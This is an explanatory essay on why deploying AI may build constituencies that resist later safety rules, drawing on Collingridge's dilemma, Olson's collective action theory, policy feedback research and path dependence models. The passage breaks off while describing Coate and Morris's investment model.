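# How AI deployment creates groups that resist later safety rules

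## The claim that deployment makes later safety rules harder

Deployment is the move of an AI system from training and testing into real use by the public, businesses or governments. Some writers on AI policy argue that deployment makes later safety rules harder to pass, because some of the people, firms and agencies that come to depend on a system will oppose rules that would restrict it. A safety rule here means any binding requirement intended to reduce harm from AI, such as a duty to disclose test results or a limit on training, release or use.

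Suppose a legislature considers a rule that requires a chatbot's developer to put each model through independent safety tests and to keep any model that fails off the market. If the chatbot has not yet launched, the developer and its investors stand to lose some months and some money, and almost nobody else has a stake. If the legislature considers the same rule three years later, when the chatbot has several hundred million users, far more people would notice it, because a failed test would remove a tool that students, programmers, call centres and government offices use every day. The largest AI assistants already have hundreds of millions of users.

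### The five premises

The reasoning behind this contrast can be called the constituency argument. A constituency is a group that shares a stake in a policy and can put pressure on lawmakers, either by organising or merely because lawmakers expect it to react. The argument has five premises.

1. Deployment gives identifiable groups something to lose from restriction. Users would lose a tool, deployers (businesses and agencies that use a model in their own work or products) would lose part of their operations, and developers (the companies that build models) would lose revenue.
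2. The potential loss grows with time, as users drop older ways of working and firms build products on top of the system.
3. Those who would lose organise against restriction better than those who would gain from it.
4. Lawmakers give way to the opposition, or foresee it and do not try.
5. The same rule therefore fares worse after deployment than before: it passes later, passes in a weaker form, or fails.

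The fifth premise follows from the other four only if nothing else changes between the two dates, and usually something does. As people use AI, harms come to light and lead some people to want a rule. The argument therefore holds only if opposition to the rule grows faster than support for it.

*Virtuous Capture* (Wansley 2015), a study of interest groups in American risk regulation, gives one reason why deployment might make later safety rules harder to adopt. A group needs more influence to win a tax or a restriction than a subsidy, partly because of the politics of public budgets and partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. A testing rule introduced after launch threatens something that people have come to regard as theirs, while the same rule before launch withholds something that nobody has yet.

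Barnett (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in *The Closing Window*. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. One is society's growing dependence on AI, together with public support for it; another is the influence of AI companies. As AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible drawbacks of restraint grow, and the companies gain money and political influence to lobby with. Barnett rates dependence and public support as difficult to reverse, but company influence as reversible. Barnett reasons about what dependence would do and does not test the effect on any past rule. Political scientists have studied the general process as policy feedback, in which an existing policy changes the interests that shape later policy.

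### The Collingridge dilemma

The worry that control comes too late predates the current debate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that a technology's harms can be avoided only if somebody knows that they exist or are coming and the technology can still be changed to avoid them. These conditions seldom hold at the same time.

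*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 society could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time those problems were clear, control had become what Collingridge calls "costly and slow". The dilemma is therefore one of knowledge early on, when nobody knows enough to justify a rule, and of power later, when people know enough but can no longer act easily.

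The constituency argument is only part of the power half of Collingridge's dilemma. Croy reads Collingridge as arguing that technologies become hard to change because they grow to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives a more political explanation, in which groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control. Filling stations and road networks, for example, make the car hard to replace even if every driver wanted to give it up, whereas motorists and car makers can block a restriction even where good substitutes exist. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that Collingridge did want to shift control of technology away from incumbent interests, and that researchers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage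 with the rest of his work.

The record of regulation contradicts the unqualified form of the dilemma, which would make effective control impossible. The UCLA Law Review article surveys some forty years of environmental and safety regulation in the United States and other industrial democracies and finds a good deal of success. Advocates of pollution control often lost the first round or two but won later, because the growing harm strengthened the case for a rule and new control methods made compliance cheaper. Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, has a far better safety record than critics in the 1970s expected. The article attributes this partly to layered safety systems and the small number of facilities that regulators had to watch.

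On the fifth premise, the pollution record suggests that rules are delayed more than permanently defeated. Delay is tolerable only if what is damaged in the meantime can recover, and the article attaches this condition to its verdict. It also lists the kinds of risk that societies have managed badly, including risks from diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities. A general-purpose AI model closely fits that description.

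Croy also objects to the knowledge half of the dilemma. He argues that most technologies fall between total ignorance and full entrenchment, so people can predict their effects to some degree. He says it was much easier to forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 than those of the car in 1908. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments should act early on AI, with rules that can adapt, and presents the European Union's AI Act as a model. It adds that Collingridge never thought the dilemma insurmountable; his remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

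### Why small groups out-organise large ones

The third premise draws on the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued against the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to further it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who contributed nothing, and in a large group no single contribution is likely to decide the outcome. A self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others. In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) calculates that each member of a group of ten identical members receives a tenth of the benefit of its own effort, while each member of a group of a million receives a millionth.

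Suppose, for illustration, that a testing rule would cost four developers $2 billion in total, or $500 million each, and would spare 200 million people $4 billion in harm, or $20 each. A $10 million lobbying campaign shifts the odds of passage by five percentage points. That shift is worth $25 million to each developer, so any one of them would profit from opposing the rule even if it paid for the whole campaign. A campaign for the rule would be worth $200 million to the public, twenty times its cost, but only $1 to each person, and no single donation would make a noticeable difference. So only the campaign against the rule goes ahead, even though the rule's benefits are twice its costs.

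Large groups can organise if they offer members something that non-members cannot get, which Olson calls a selective incentive. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Industries often need such incentives less because they contain few firms. Olson cites 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than twenty members.

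This logic supports the third premise for developers and the largest deployers, but not for ordinary users. Olson expects groups like several hundred million people who each value a chatbot a little to stay unorganised, as he does the people whom the rule would protect. If users have political influence, it is mostly because lawmakers expect them to react. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) describes this kind of influence among "inattentive publics", voters who ignore the detail of policy but whom an instigator can rouse. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader never organised consumers in any number, but he labelled votes in Congress as for or against them. After he had roused the public several times, the label alone worried some legislators.

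Melnick's cases fit poorly with the constituency argument, because the people who mastered this technique wanted more regulation. By Olson's logic, clean air should have had few defenders against well-organised polluters. Yet Congress passed strict environmental laws, environmental groups survived, and companies spent enormous sums on pollution control. Melnick concludes that Olson's model was "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". Olson himself observed that single industries win tariffs and tax loopholes on matters that concern few others, but that business as a whole is a large, poorly organised group that failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. So the AI industry can more easily get its way on an obscure technical standard for models than on a rule that the whole country is arguing about.

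### Where an AI testing rule falls in Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson considered both the people a policy burdens and the people it benefits. He set out this scheme in a 1980 volume. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of that volume, summarises the scheme's four combinations. The examples below come from a Stanford GSB teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

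| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Telecommunications |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client politics | Rivers and harbours projects |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing tax loopholes |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases |

Before deployment, an AI testing rule involves entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers would pay for it and the general public would benefit. Wansley finds this pattern in risk regulation generally. Such rules tend to pass when someone like Nader takes up the cause and makes it embarrassing to oppose them.

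Deployment changes who bears the rule's costs. Firms that have built products on the model now face concentrated losses of their own, and users face small, scattered ones, so the rule moves part of the way towards majoritarian politics. That shift alone need not hurt the rule's chances, since costs spread over millions of people give each of them little reason to fight. The danger is that developers, who were organised from the start, can now present their own costs as a loss to everybody who uses the product.

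According to DeLong, the legal scholar Peter Schuck objects to the table because often nobody knows in advance how a regulation's costs and benefits will be distributed. With AI, the benefits of a safety rule are harder to identify than the costs. A user can say what she would lose if a chatbot disappeared, but nobody can name the people a safety test would have saved.

### Capture, technical lock-in and public enthusiasm

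The constituency argument is easy to confuse with the charge of regulatory capture. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the Harvard Business School professor David Moss, who define capture as a consistent or repeated shift in regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, which the industry itself intends and brings about. Because the public interest is hard to define, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to identify it is to look at the statutes the legislature has passed.

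On that reading, capture requires an existing law whose goals the industry defeats. A constituency can stop a law from being passed, and it may include nurses or translators who have no tie to the industry and would suffer real losses under it. Giving way to them might even be the right decision.

Both kinds of claim are easy to make without enough evidence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that observers diagnose capture wherever regulation disappoints them, on evidence that makes it plausible but does not prove it. A policy may persist because of inertia, public support, or American institutions, such as the filibuster and the presidential veto, that make any change difficult. Likewise, an AI rule that fails after wide deployment may have failed for reasons that would also have defeated it before deployment.

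Technical lock-in is a different kind of obstacle. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routine can make a technological path difficult or impossible to reverse, so the timing of regulation matters as much as its content. Barnett gives a purely technical example. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can copy them like any other file, and a government might never be able to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. A rule requiring deletion could therefore fail even if every legislator supported it. The constituency argument concerns rules that regulators could enforce but lawmakers decline to pass. The rising cost of switching, which economists study under the heading of increasing returns, can contribute to both problems.

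Barnett treats public support for AI separately from dependence on it, and observes that companies can win support by promising benefits that no system has yet delivered. People can be enthusiastic about AI they have never used, while some who dislike it would still object if they lost access to their employer's system halfway through a project. Polls on how people feel about AI are therefore weak evidence of what they would do to keep it.

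### What different rules would take away

How much opposition a safety rule provokes depends on what those affected stand to lose, which varies widely from rule to rule. Withdrawing a product already in use takes something from everyone who relies on it. The first two premises apply fully in this case, and users, deployers and developers all have the same reason to object.

A limit on the next generation of models does not affect current products, so users lose only improvements they have not yet seen. The heavy losses fall on developers and on investors who financed data centres because they expected continued progress. Barnett himself proposes such a limit. Governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, but people could keep using existing models. One reason for this design is that it makes restraint less materially harmful and less politically difficult.

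Requirements to test or disclose are the least threatening safety rules. Developers have to spend money and staff time on them and perhaps give up some secrecy, but most users would never notice them. A developer may still fight them hard, but it will have trouble getting anyone else to join.

The testing rule in the opening example can belong to any of these categories, depending on what happens when a model fails the test. If the developer only has to publish the result, the rule is a disclosure duty. If failure blocks release and the rule covers only new models, it limits the next generation, and existing users keep what they have. Failure means withdrawal only if the rule also covers models already in service. A legislature that acts late can avoid much of the opposition by exempting existing products, but those products then go untested. Barnett's plan likewise permits the use of existing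 models only on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If a widely used model turned out to be that dangerous, a government would have to restrict the product itself, and would face opposition from both its users and the industry.

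## How policies and products create their own defenders

Research on policy feedback, the way existing policies shape later ones, is some of the best evidence for the constituency argument because it follows groups from when a law first benefited them to when they fought to keep it. However, most of that research concerns public programmes such as pensions, while AI reaches most people as a commercial product.

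### From tariffs to pensions

In *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (2012), the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell traces policy feedback research to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 book about the American tariff revision of 1929–30. A tariff taxes imports and so raises the profits of the domestic firms that compete with them. Those firms then have more to lose if the tariff is repealed, and more money to spend on keeping it. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". Wilson's scheme of concentrated and diffuse costs came a generation later, when scholars tried to predict the type of political conflict from the type of policy.

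In her 1992 history of pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War, Theda Skocpol describes how more veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, the largest veterans' association, as Congress expanded the pensions. The association then set up a committee in Washington to lobby on pensions. The scheme also became notorious for corruption, which gave people a reason to distrust similar schemes, and Campbell notes that this held back universal public pensions in the United States for decades.

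Paul Pierson, in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), divided such effects into two kinds. Resource effects are material: a policy gives people something to defend, such as an income, and sometimes the means to defend it, such as money, free time or an organisation. Interpretive effects concern what people learn from a policy, including what their interests are, who their allies might be and whether political action is likely to work. Pierson thought schemes like Wilson's too simple, because a single policy has several politically important features, and their effects depend on the country's parties and institutions. An AI testing rule's place in Wilson's table is therefore only a rough guide to the opposition it would meet.

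### How Social Security organised older Americans

The best-known case of policy feedback is Social Security, the US federal pension programme. In the early twentieth century, according to Harvard Magazine, older men generally worked as long as they could and then relied on family or charity. Congress created Social Security in 1935, but at first the programme paid small pensions to only a fraction of retirees. *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of Campbell's 2003 book, reports that as late as the 1950s older people were less politically active than younger people.

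By the 1970s nearly all older Americans received a pension, and Congress had tied benefits to inflation. Medicare, the public health insurance Congress added in 1965, had also improved their health. Campbell argues in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* that this expansion of benefits made older people able to take part in politics, gave them a reason to, and gave others a reason to recruit them.

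Older people's free time shows the first of these changes. *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002) uses a 1990 survey in which people aged 65 and over reported more than twelve hours of free time a day, compared with five for those aged 35 to 49. The older group's family incomes were only 53 per cent of the younger group's, but 88 per cent per person, because older people lived in smaller households.

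In a 1981 survey, 81 per cent of older people followed news about Social Security closely, compared with 54 per cent of younger adults. No age group showed as much interest in any other issue on the list. Older people were also easier to recruit, because a pension that starts at a set age turns a scattered population into an identifiable group. Political parties and AARP, the main American association for older people, courted this group. AARP attracted members partly by offering insurance that filled gaps in Medicare, the kind of selective incentive that Olson thought large groups need.

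By the early 1980s older Americans had overtaken younger ones in voting, giving to campaigns and contacting officials. In 1996 they were 7 per cent more likely to vote than people aged 35 to 64, and 27 per cent more likely than people under 35. Twelve per cent of them gave money to a campaign, against 9 per cent of the middle group and 3 per cent of the youngest. When the Reagan administration tried in 1981 to cut Social Security benefits for early retirees and delay cost-of-living increases, older people wrote to Congress in large numbers, and the proposals soon failed. Two decades later they fought George W. Bush's plan to privatise part of Social Security. Each successful defence preserved the income and free time that allowed older people to campaign.

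Campbell's best evidence against the idea that older people vote more simply because they have had longer to form the habit comes from differences among older people. In 1992 Social Security supplied 82 per cent of the income of the poorest fifth of older Americans, but 18 per cent for the richest fifth. Richer people are more active on most issues, but Campbell found the reverse on Social Security. Poorer recipients were more likely to write to officials about it, and the richest were also less likely to vote or donate with the programme in mind. The letters are stronger evidence than the votes because a letter usually concerns a single subject.

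People who depend on a programme do not always defend it. Recipients of American cash welfare rely heavily on the government, yet they take part in politics less than their incomes and education would predict. Their benefits are too small to help much, and Campbell reports that many come to distrust government in general after dealing with caseworkers whose decisions seem arbitrary. Similarly, someone who relies on a chatbot every day may never defend it politically if she has no organisation to join and no reason to think a complaint would work.

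Social Security's recipients took more than forty years to become the most politically active age group. During the Second World War, when the programme had few beneficiaries and many opponents, its own officials did much of the work of protecting it. AI assistants gained users far faster than Social Security gained pensioners, but rapid adoption does not give those users the shared identity or the organisations that took decades to form around pensions.

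### Five types of feedback mechanism

Researchers have since sorted the ways a policy can affect later policy into five broad types. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Type | How it works in public policy | What AI deployment could do |
|---|---|---|
| Economic returns | People spend time and money adapting to a policy, and would lose that investment if it changed | Lead a hospital to rebuild its record-keeping around one model and retrain its staff |
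| Sociopolitical | Benefits strengthen the groups that receive them; losses provoke other groups to organise | Give firms that build on a model enough revenue to fund a trade association |
| Informational and interpretive | Officials and voters judge a policy by its visible results and by how deserving its beneficiaries seem | Convince legislators, after years without a disaster, that testing is unnecessary |
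| Fiscal | A secure source of money protects a programme; rising costs expose it to cuts | Let a city shrink its call-centre budget, so that a later restriction would require new spending |
| State capacity | Agencies gain staff and skills, and the officials who run a programme come to defend it | Create an office in a tax authority whose staff run AI audits and argue for keeping them |

Each type can also weaken support for a policy, an effect researchers call self-undermining feedback. For example, Social Security's own payroll tax usually keeps the programme out of annual budget fights, but the risk that this money would run short helped push Congress to reform the programme in 1977 and 1983.

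The first two types correspond to the opening premises of the constituency argument, which concern what people stand to lose and how that loss grows. The informational type can block a safety rule without any constituency. For example, legislators might drop a testing requirement because nothing has gone wrong so far. They may have misread the evidence, but nobody pressured them. An observer who saw only that the rule had failed could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI users had influenced the decision.

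A weak early rule can have a similar effect. Campbell has argued that a partial solution reduces demand for a full one. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid covered the old and the poor, the two groups that private insurers found hardest to serve. Once those groups were at least partly covered, the campaign for universal insurance lost much of its force. A disclosure law for AI could likewise satisfy enough people to stall a stricter testing law.

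### Can a product act like a policy?

An obvious objection to applying this research to AI is that chatbots are products rather than policies. No legislature voted to provide them, and no law entitles anyone to keep using them. A company can raise the price or close the service, and its customers have no claim on the government if it does.

Evidence also suggests that feedback weakens when people cannot see the government's role in what they receive. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, let people under 26 stay on their parents' insurance. Millions used this popular provision, but it did not raise voter turnout among young people, perhaps because the insurance was private and their parents paid for it. *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* (Galvin and Thurston, 2018) argues more generally that constituencies rarely form around a policy when its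 beneficiaries do not connect it with the government.

The usual reply is that leaving a product unregulated is itself a policy choice, and people adapt to it. Firms invest on the assumption that the law will stay as it is, and customers arrange their work around what the firms sell. Sometimes the legislature writes that choice into law, as Congress did in Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

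American health insurance is the closest precedent for AI in the pensions-and-welfare literature. Employers began to offer insurance widely during the Second World War, and the government later subsidised it through the tax code. Campbell, citing Jacob Hacker, writes that this gave insurers, employers and insured workers a stake in private cover, and that their opposition blocked reform for many years. A privately sold benefit can therefore create defenders, but these defenders were protecting a tax subsidy as well as a product, so the case is a better guide to AI that governments fund or buy than to chatbots that people pay for themselves.

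The point about visibility is also weaker once a rule threatens to take something away. A user who has never thought about AI law would notice a ban on her chatbot, and she could easily find out who voted for it. Something like this happened with the Affordable Care Act. The law let states choose whether to expand Medicaid, and approval of the law was higher in states that did, but only after the 2016 election made repeal a real possibility. Until then, beneficiaries had shown little sign of being a constituency.

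On balance, the reply works well for resource effects. A firm that has rebuilt its operations around a model would have to pay to change them back, whether a government or a company had supplied the model. The reply applies less clearly to interpretive effects. Pensioners defended Social Security partly because they felt their years of contributions had earned them a right to it, and it is unclear whether people feel that way about a software subscription. The claim also needs evidence that people relied on the law staying as it was, because if every absence of a law counts as a policy, the theory can explain any outcome.

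Research on energy is more relevant to AI because it concerns technologies that companies build and sell. In *Technology as a driver of climate and energy politics*, Schmidt and Sewerin (2017) argue that technological change can alter politics as well as result from it. National subsidies made renewable energy cheaper much faster than analysts had expected. By the time of the Paris climate negotiations, many governments saw low-carbon technology as a source of industries and jobs, whereas earlier talks had mostly been about how to share a burden. Schmidt and Sewerin add that political groups form around technologies out of belief as well as economic interest. They acknowledge that research had yet to establish the causal links or test them quantitatively.

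### German energy politics, 1983 to 2013

Two years later, the same researchers and Nicolas Schmid studied how Germany's energy policies had changed the coalitions that supported coal, nuclear power and renewables (Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt, 2019, *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback*). They chose three parliamentary terms in which the technologies competed especially hard (1983–87, 1998–2002 and 2009–13). To map which actors supported which technology in each term, they coded 3,900 statements by 288 actors, including firms, parties and associations, from 3,387 articles in a national newspaper, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. They then read the records of 30 parliamentary debates to work out why the coalitions had changed.

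In the first term, most actors supported coal, nuclear power or both, and the coalition for renewables was small. By the third term, the renewables coalition was the largest of the three, and the other two had shrunk considerably. Schmid and colleagues describe four movements behind this shift and link each to a mechanism based on Pierson's two kinds of effect.

Two of the movements came from changes in resources. New actors appeared on the renewables side after the government began to support the technology, most strongly through a 2000 law that set fixed, subsidised prices for renewable electricity. Renewable capacity grew from about 7 gigawatts in 2000 to 85 in 2015, and industry associations, research institutes and suppliers such as Naturstrom AG grew up alongside it. Schmid and colleagues call this a positive resource mechanism. The negative version removed actors such as Siemens, which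 had built all seventeen of Germany's nuclear power plants but left the reactor business after the government decided in 2002 and again in 2011 to phase out nuclear power.

In the other two movements, established parties changed their minds. The Social Democrats dissociated themselves from nuclear power, citing its technical failures, costs and risks, which Schmid and colleagues count as a negative interpretive mechanism. The Christian Democrats came to associate themselves with renewables through a positive interpretive mechanism. In the 1980s they had pointed to Growian, a failed experimental wind turbine, as a sign that renewables could never replace other sources on a large scale. By the third term they were citing falling costs and new jobs. The Social Democrats' shift began before the Chernobyl accident and the Christian Democrats' before Fukushima, so neither disaster can have started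 them.

Resources and beliefs are harder to separate than this scheme implies. Nuclear power competed with coal, and the coal industry was a traditional constituency of the Social Democrats, so the party had interests at stake as well as beliefs.

The growth of the renewables coalition fits the constituency argument, because public support created a market that attracted firms, which then spoke up for the technology. Nuclear power is harder to explain this way. It began the period with a network of plants, one of the country's largest engineering companies and support from most of the political establishment, yet it lost many of its defenders within thirty years. Large-scale deployment did not protect it once governments had turned against it and a subsidised rival was growing. An AI company whose product has no good substitute would be in a stronger position than nuclear power was.

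Schmid and colleagues picked Germany as an extreme case of policy-driven technological change, so the effects are probably weaker in most other places. They did not compare the influence of policy with that of public opinion, party competition or single events. The coalitions also overlapped heavily. The three terms scored 0.14, 0.24 and 0.09 on a standard measure of how cleanly a network divides into groups, where researchers usually look for about 0.4. The largest gap here is that they did not test whether the coalitions' growth and decline explain later laws, as they propose. The constituency argument depends on that link.

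### Causation, size and the choice of cases

Even when the link between an early policy and a later one is well documented, a third factor may explain both. Suppose a country with a powerful road lobby reserves its fuel tax for building roads, and thirty years later still spends heavily on them. Reserving the tax may have protected the spending, or the lobby may have stayed powerful throughout. AI poses the same problem, because the largest developers had money and political access before most people had used their products.

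Researchers can avoid this problem when chance decides who benefits. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, and coverage raised turnout among the low-income adults involved by about 7 per cent in that year's presidential election. The effect soon faded. A similar pattern followed the Affordable Care Act. Galvin and Thurston cite a study in which registration and turnout rose by up to three percentage points in 2014 in counties with larger gains in insurance coverage, but the increase had disappeared by 2016.

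Many policies seem to produce no supporters. Campbell reports that the American welfare reform of 1996 and a major change to Medicare in 2003 left attitudes to the programmes largely unchanged. Sometimes the public wants less spending after the government has spent more. A year after Congress passed a $787 billion economic stimulus in 2009, almost two-thirds of respondents to a Pew survey did not believe it had created jobs.

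Galvin and Thurston conclude that parties should not count on policies to win them loyal voters. Their evidence is still worrying for AI safety rules, because where a policy did gain defenders, they tended to support the policy itself and not the party behind it. In a 2010 poll of AARP members, 95 per cent thought it important that a candidate pledge to protect Social Security, and support for the programme was strong among older people of both parties. Such a constituency doesn't help build a party, but it is very effective at blocking laws because neither party can risk offending it.

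The choice of cases makes it hard to say how common such constituencies are. Early researchers wanted to explain why welfare programmes survived attempts to cut them, so they mostly studied large, lasting programmes in the United States and Europe. More recent researchers have paid more attention to failures and reversals, though they still generally expect self-reinforcing feedback to prevail most of the time. But researchers chose to study Social Security knowing that its recipients had already organised, so a legislature cannot use that case to estimate how likely AI users are to organise.

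## Why turning back costs more with time

The second premise of the constituency argument is that the longer people have relied on something, the more they have to lose if it is restricted. Economists explain this with increasing returns, where each step along a path raises the benefit of continuing relative to switching. A company that has spent three years training its staff on an AI system gets more out of a fourth year than a newcomer gets out of its first, and would lose more by stopping.

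Social scientists often call such processes path-dependent, although some use the term to mean only that history matters. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses it only for cases in which a choice becomes harder to reverse the longer people have followed it. The extreme case is lock-in, where switching is so hard that no adopter or lawmaker will do it, even if the alternative would be better for everyone.

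### The Polya urn

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with a Polya urn. A large urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red next rises from a half to two thirds, an increase of 17 percentage points. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, adding one more changes the chance by less than a tenth of a point. The mixture therefore settles down, at a proportion that depends largely on the luck of the first few draws. Someone who filled the urn a hundred times would probably end up with a hundred different mixtures.

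Pierson takes four properties of increasing returns from the economist W. Brian Arthur. Nobody can predict at the start which outcome will prevail. The process becomes less flexible as it goes on, so a push that would have changed the result early has little effect later. Early accidents have lasting effects because they change the odds of later events instead of cancelling out. The outcome may also be inefficient, bringing smaller benefits in the long run than an option that was abandoned early.

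The urn example shows the first three properties but not inefficiency, because a red ball is worth no more than a black one, and nobody in it makes choices. Arthur's model of competing technologies adds both choices and payoffs.

### A worked example of adoption

Suppose two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time, choose the one with the higher payoff, and keep it. Technology A has a payoff of 10, plus 1 for each person who has already adopted it. Technology B has a payoff of 4, plus 3 for each earlier adopter of B. These figures are adapted from a 1989 table by Arthur, which *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reproduces. In that table, payoffs rise by the same amounts with every ten adoptions.

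The first person compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 11 with 4 and also chooses A, as does everyone after that. But if the first four people had chosen B, the fifth would have received 16 from B, compared with the 14 that the fifth adopter of A receives. Over twenty adopters, A yields 390 in total, while B would have yielded 650.

A government that wanted people to use B could subsidise it. Arthur (1983) points out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that the subsidy would have to close the gap between A's payoff after all its adoptions and B's payoff at its starting point. That gap widens with every adoption of A. The last column of the table gives the total subsidy needed before B's payoff at least matches A's without help.

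| Earlier adoptions of A | A pays the next person | B pays the next person | Subsidy to move that person to B | Total subsidy until B needs no more help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 26 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 51 |
| 20 | 30 | 4 | 26 | 126 |

The subsidy for the next adopter rises from 6 to 26, but the full cost of changing course rises from 9 to 126, because the government also has to subsidise more people before B can compete. A government that waits for better evidence about B may no longer be able to afford to act on that evidence.

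When all adopters are alike, as they are here, A wins whatever order people arrive in. Arthur's fuller model has two types of people with different tastes. Suppose half of them value A at 6 more than B, the other half value B at 6 more than A, and each earlier adoption of either technology adds 1 to its payoff. At first everyone follows their own taste, and the two types arrive in random order, so the lead shifts at random. Eventually one technology gets seven adoptions ahead. From then on everyone adopts the leader, even people who would have preferred the other one.

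Arthur traced increasing returns to four sources, all of which could apply to AI. An insurer that handles claims with an AI system pays a large set-up cost, which it can spread over more claims the longer it uses the system. Its staff learn how to use the system well. Repair shops and brokers connect their own software to it, which makes it more useful to everyone. People who expect the system to become standard also prepare for it, which makes that outcome more likely.

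Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the best dam sites fill up. AI could have diminishing returns too if demand for electricity or chips outran supply. Growth in use would then make AI more expensive to keep using as well as more expensive to give up.

### Why political choices are harder to reverse

Arthur's adopters choose only for themselves, whereas a legislature chooses for everyone. Pierson gives four reasons why politics is especially prone to increasing returns.

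One reason turning back gets harder with time is that political action is mostly collective. A new pressure group is hard to start, and people are more willing to join if they expect others to do so. Groups that get started often last a long time. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on 58 American voluntary associations, nearly all of which had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population. Forty of them dated from before 1900, and ten of those still exceeded 1 per cent a century or more after their founding. The study covers only groups that had already become very large, so it doesn't show how many new groups fail. But if AI deployers set up an association to fight one bill, they can fight the next one with much less effort.

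Politics also works through many institutions, including laws. A dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere, but a law binds everyone in its territory, including those who dislike it. People therefore adapt to the law as it stands, and acquire skills and business relationships that may lose their value if it changes. This is one way the resource effects Pierson described in 1993 arise.

Third, groups can use power to gain more power. For example, if AI companies persuaded Congress to stop the states from making their own AI rules, they would have fewer legislatures to lobby in later disputes. Pierson adds that when power becomes very unequal, open conflict may end because the weaker side expects to lose and stops trying. The constituency argument's fourth premise allows for this, since lawmakers may foresee opposition and never propose a rule. Such cases are hard to study because there is no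 defeated bill to examine.

The fourth reason is that politics is opaque. A firm can see from its profits that something has gone wrong, but a government has no comparable measure, and voters can seldom tell which policy caused a bad result. People also tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and filter out the rest. A legislator who is convinced that AI needs no testing might blame an accident on careless users.

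Mistakes are also harder to correct in politics than in business. Companies that perform badly lose customers to competitors, but government agencies seldom have competitors. Elected politicians also have short time horizons. When an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances in 1981, he reportedly refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem". Withdrawing a popular AI product would anger users before the next election, while the accident it prevented might have happened ten years later. Many political systems are also designed to make change difficult, for instance by requiring more than a simple majority.

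One advantage governments have over markets is that they can order everyone to switch at the same time. Pierson's example is Britain's change to metric measurements, where the main obstacle was coordination and each person's switching cost was fairly low. By the same reasoning, a government could probably move AI developers to a common testing standard more easily than it could remove a system that firms had reorganised their work around.

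Referendums offer some evidence of how long political choices last. *How long do policy changes matter* summarises a study of more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly passed or narrowly rejected after 1900. Because the votes were so close, the policies that passed should be similar in other respects to those that failed. Passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. This is strong evidence that policies persist, but it does not show how much of the persistence comes from people's investments and how much from the difficulty of passing any law. AI safety rules might persist in the same way, so narrowly passing one might have effects as lasting as narrowly rejecting it.

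In Pierson's account, path-dependent arrangements can end. They keep changing within limits until something wears down the process that sustains them. German nuclear power, for example, lost its defenders once governments had turned against it and a subsidised rival had grown.

### How an investment can change a vote

This does not yet explain how a firm's investment could defeat a rule that would otherwise have passed. The usual explanation for why policies last is that their beneficiaries organise to defend them. Coate and Morris's working paper *Policy Persistence* (1995; a later version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1999) identifies a gap in this explanation. If farmers are organised well enough to keep a subsidy, they were presumably organised well enough to win it, so its earlier introduction doesn't explain why it survives. A sceptic could likewise say that AI developers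 who block a rule after deployment might have been able to block it before.

Coate and Morris fill this gap by modeling investment. In their model, a firm can operate in either of two industries, and a government policy such as a tariff makes one of them more profitable. The firm pays a fixed cost each time it moves between them. In the second of two periods, an official decides whether the policy applies. The official cares about the country's total wealth and their own income, and the firm can offer them a payment in return for the policy.

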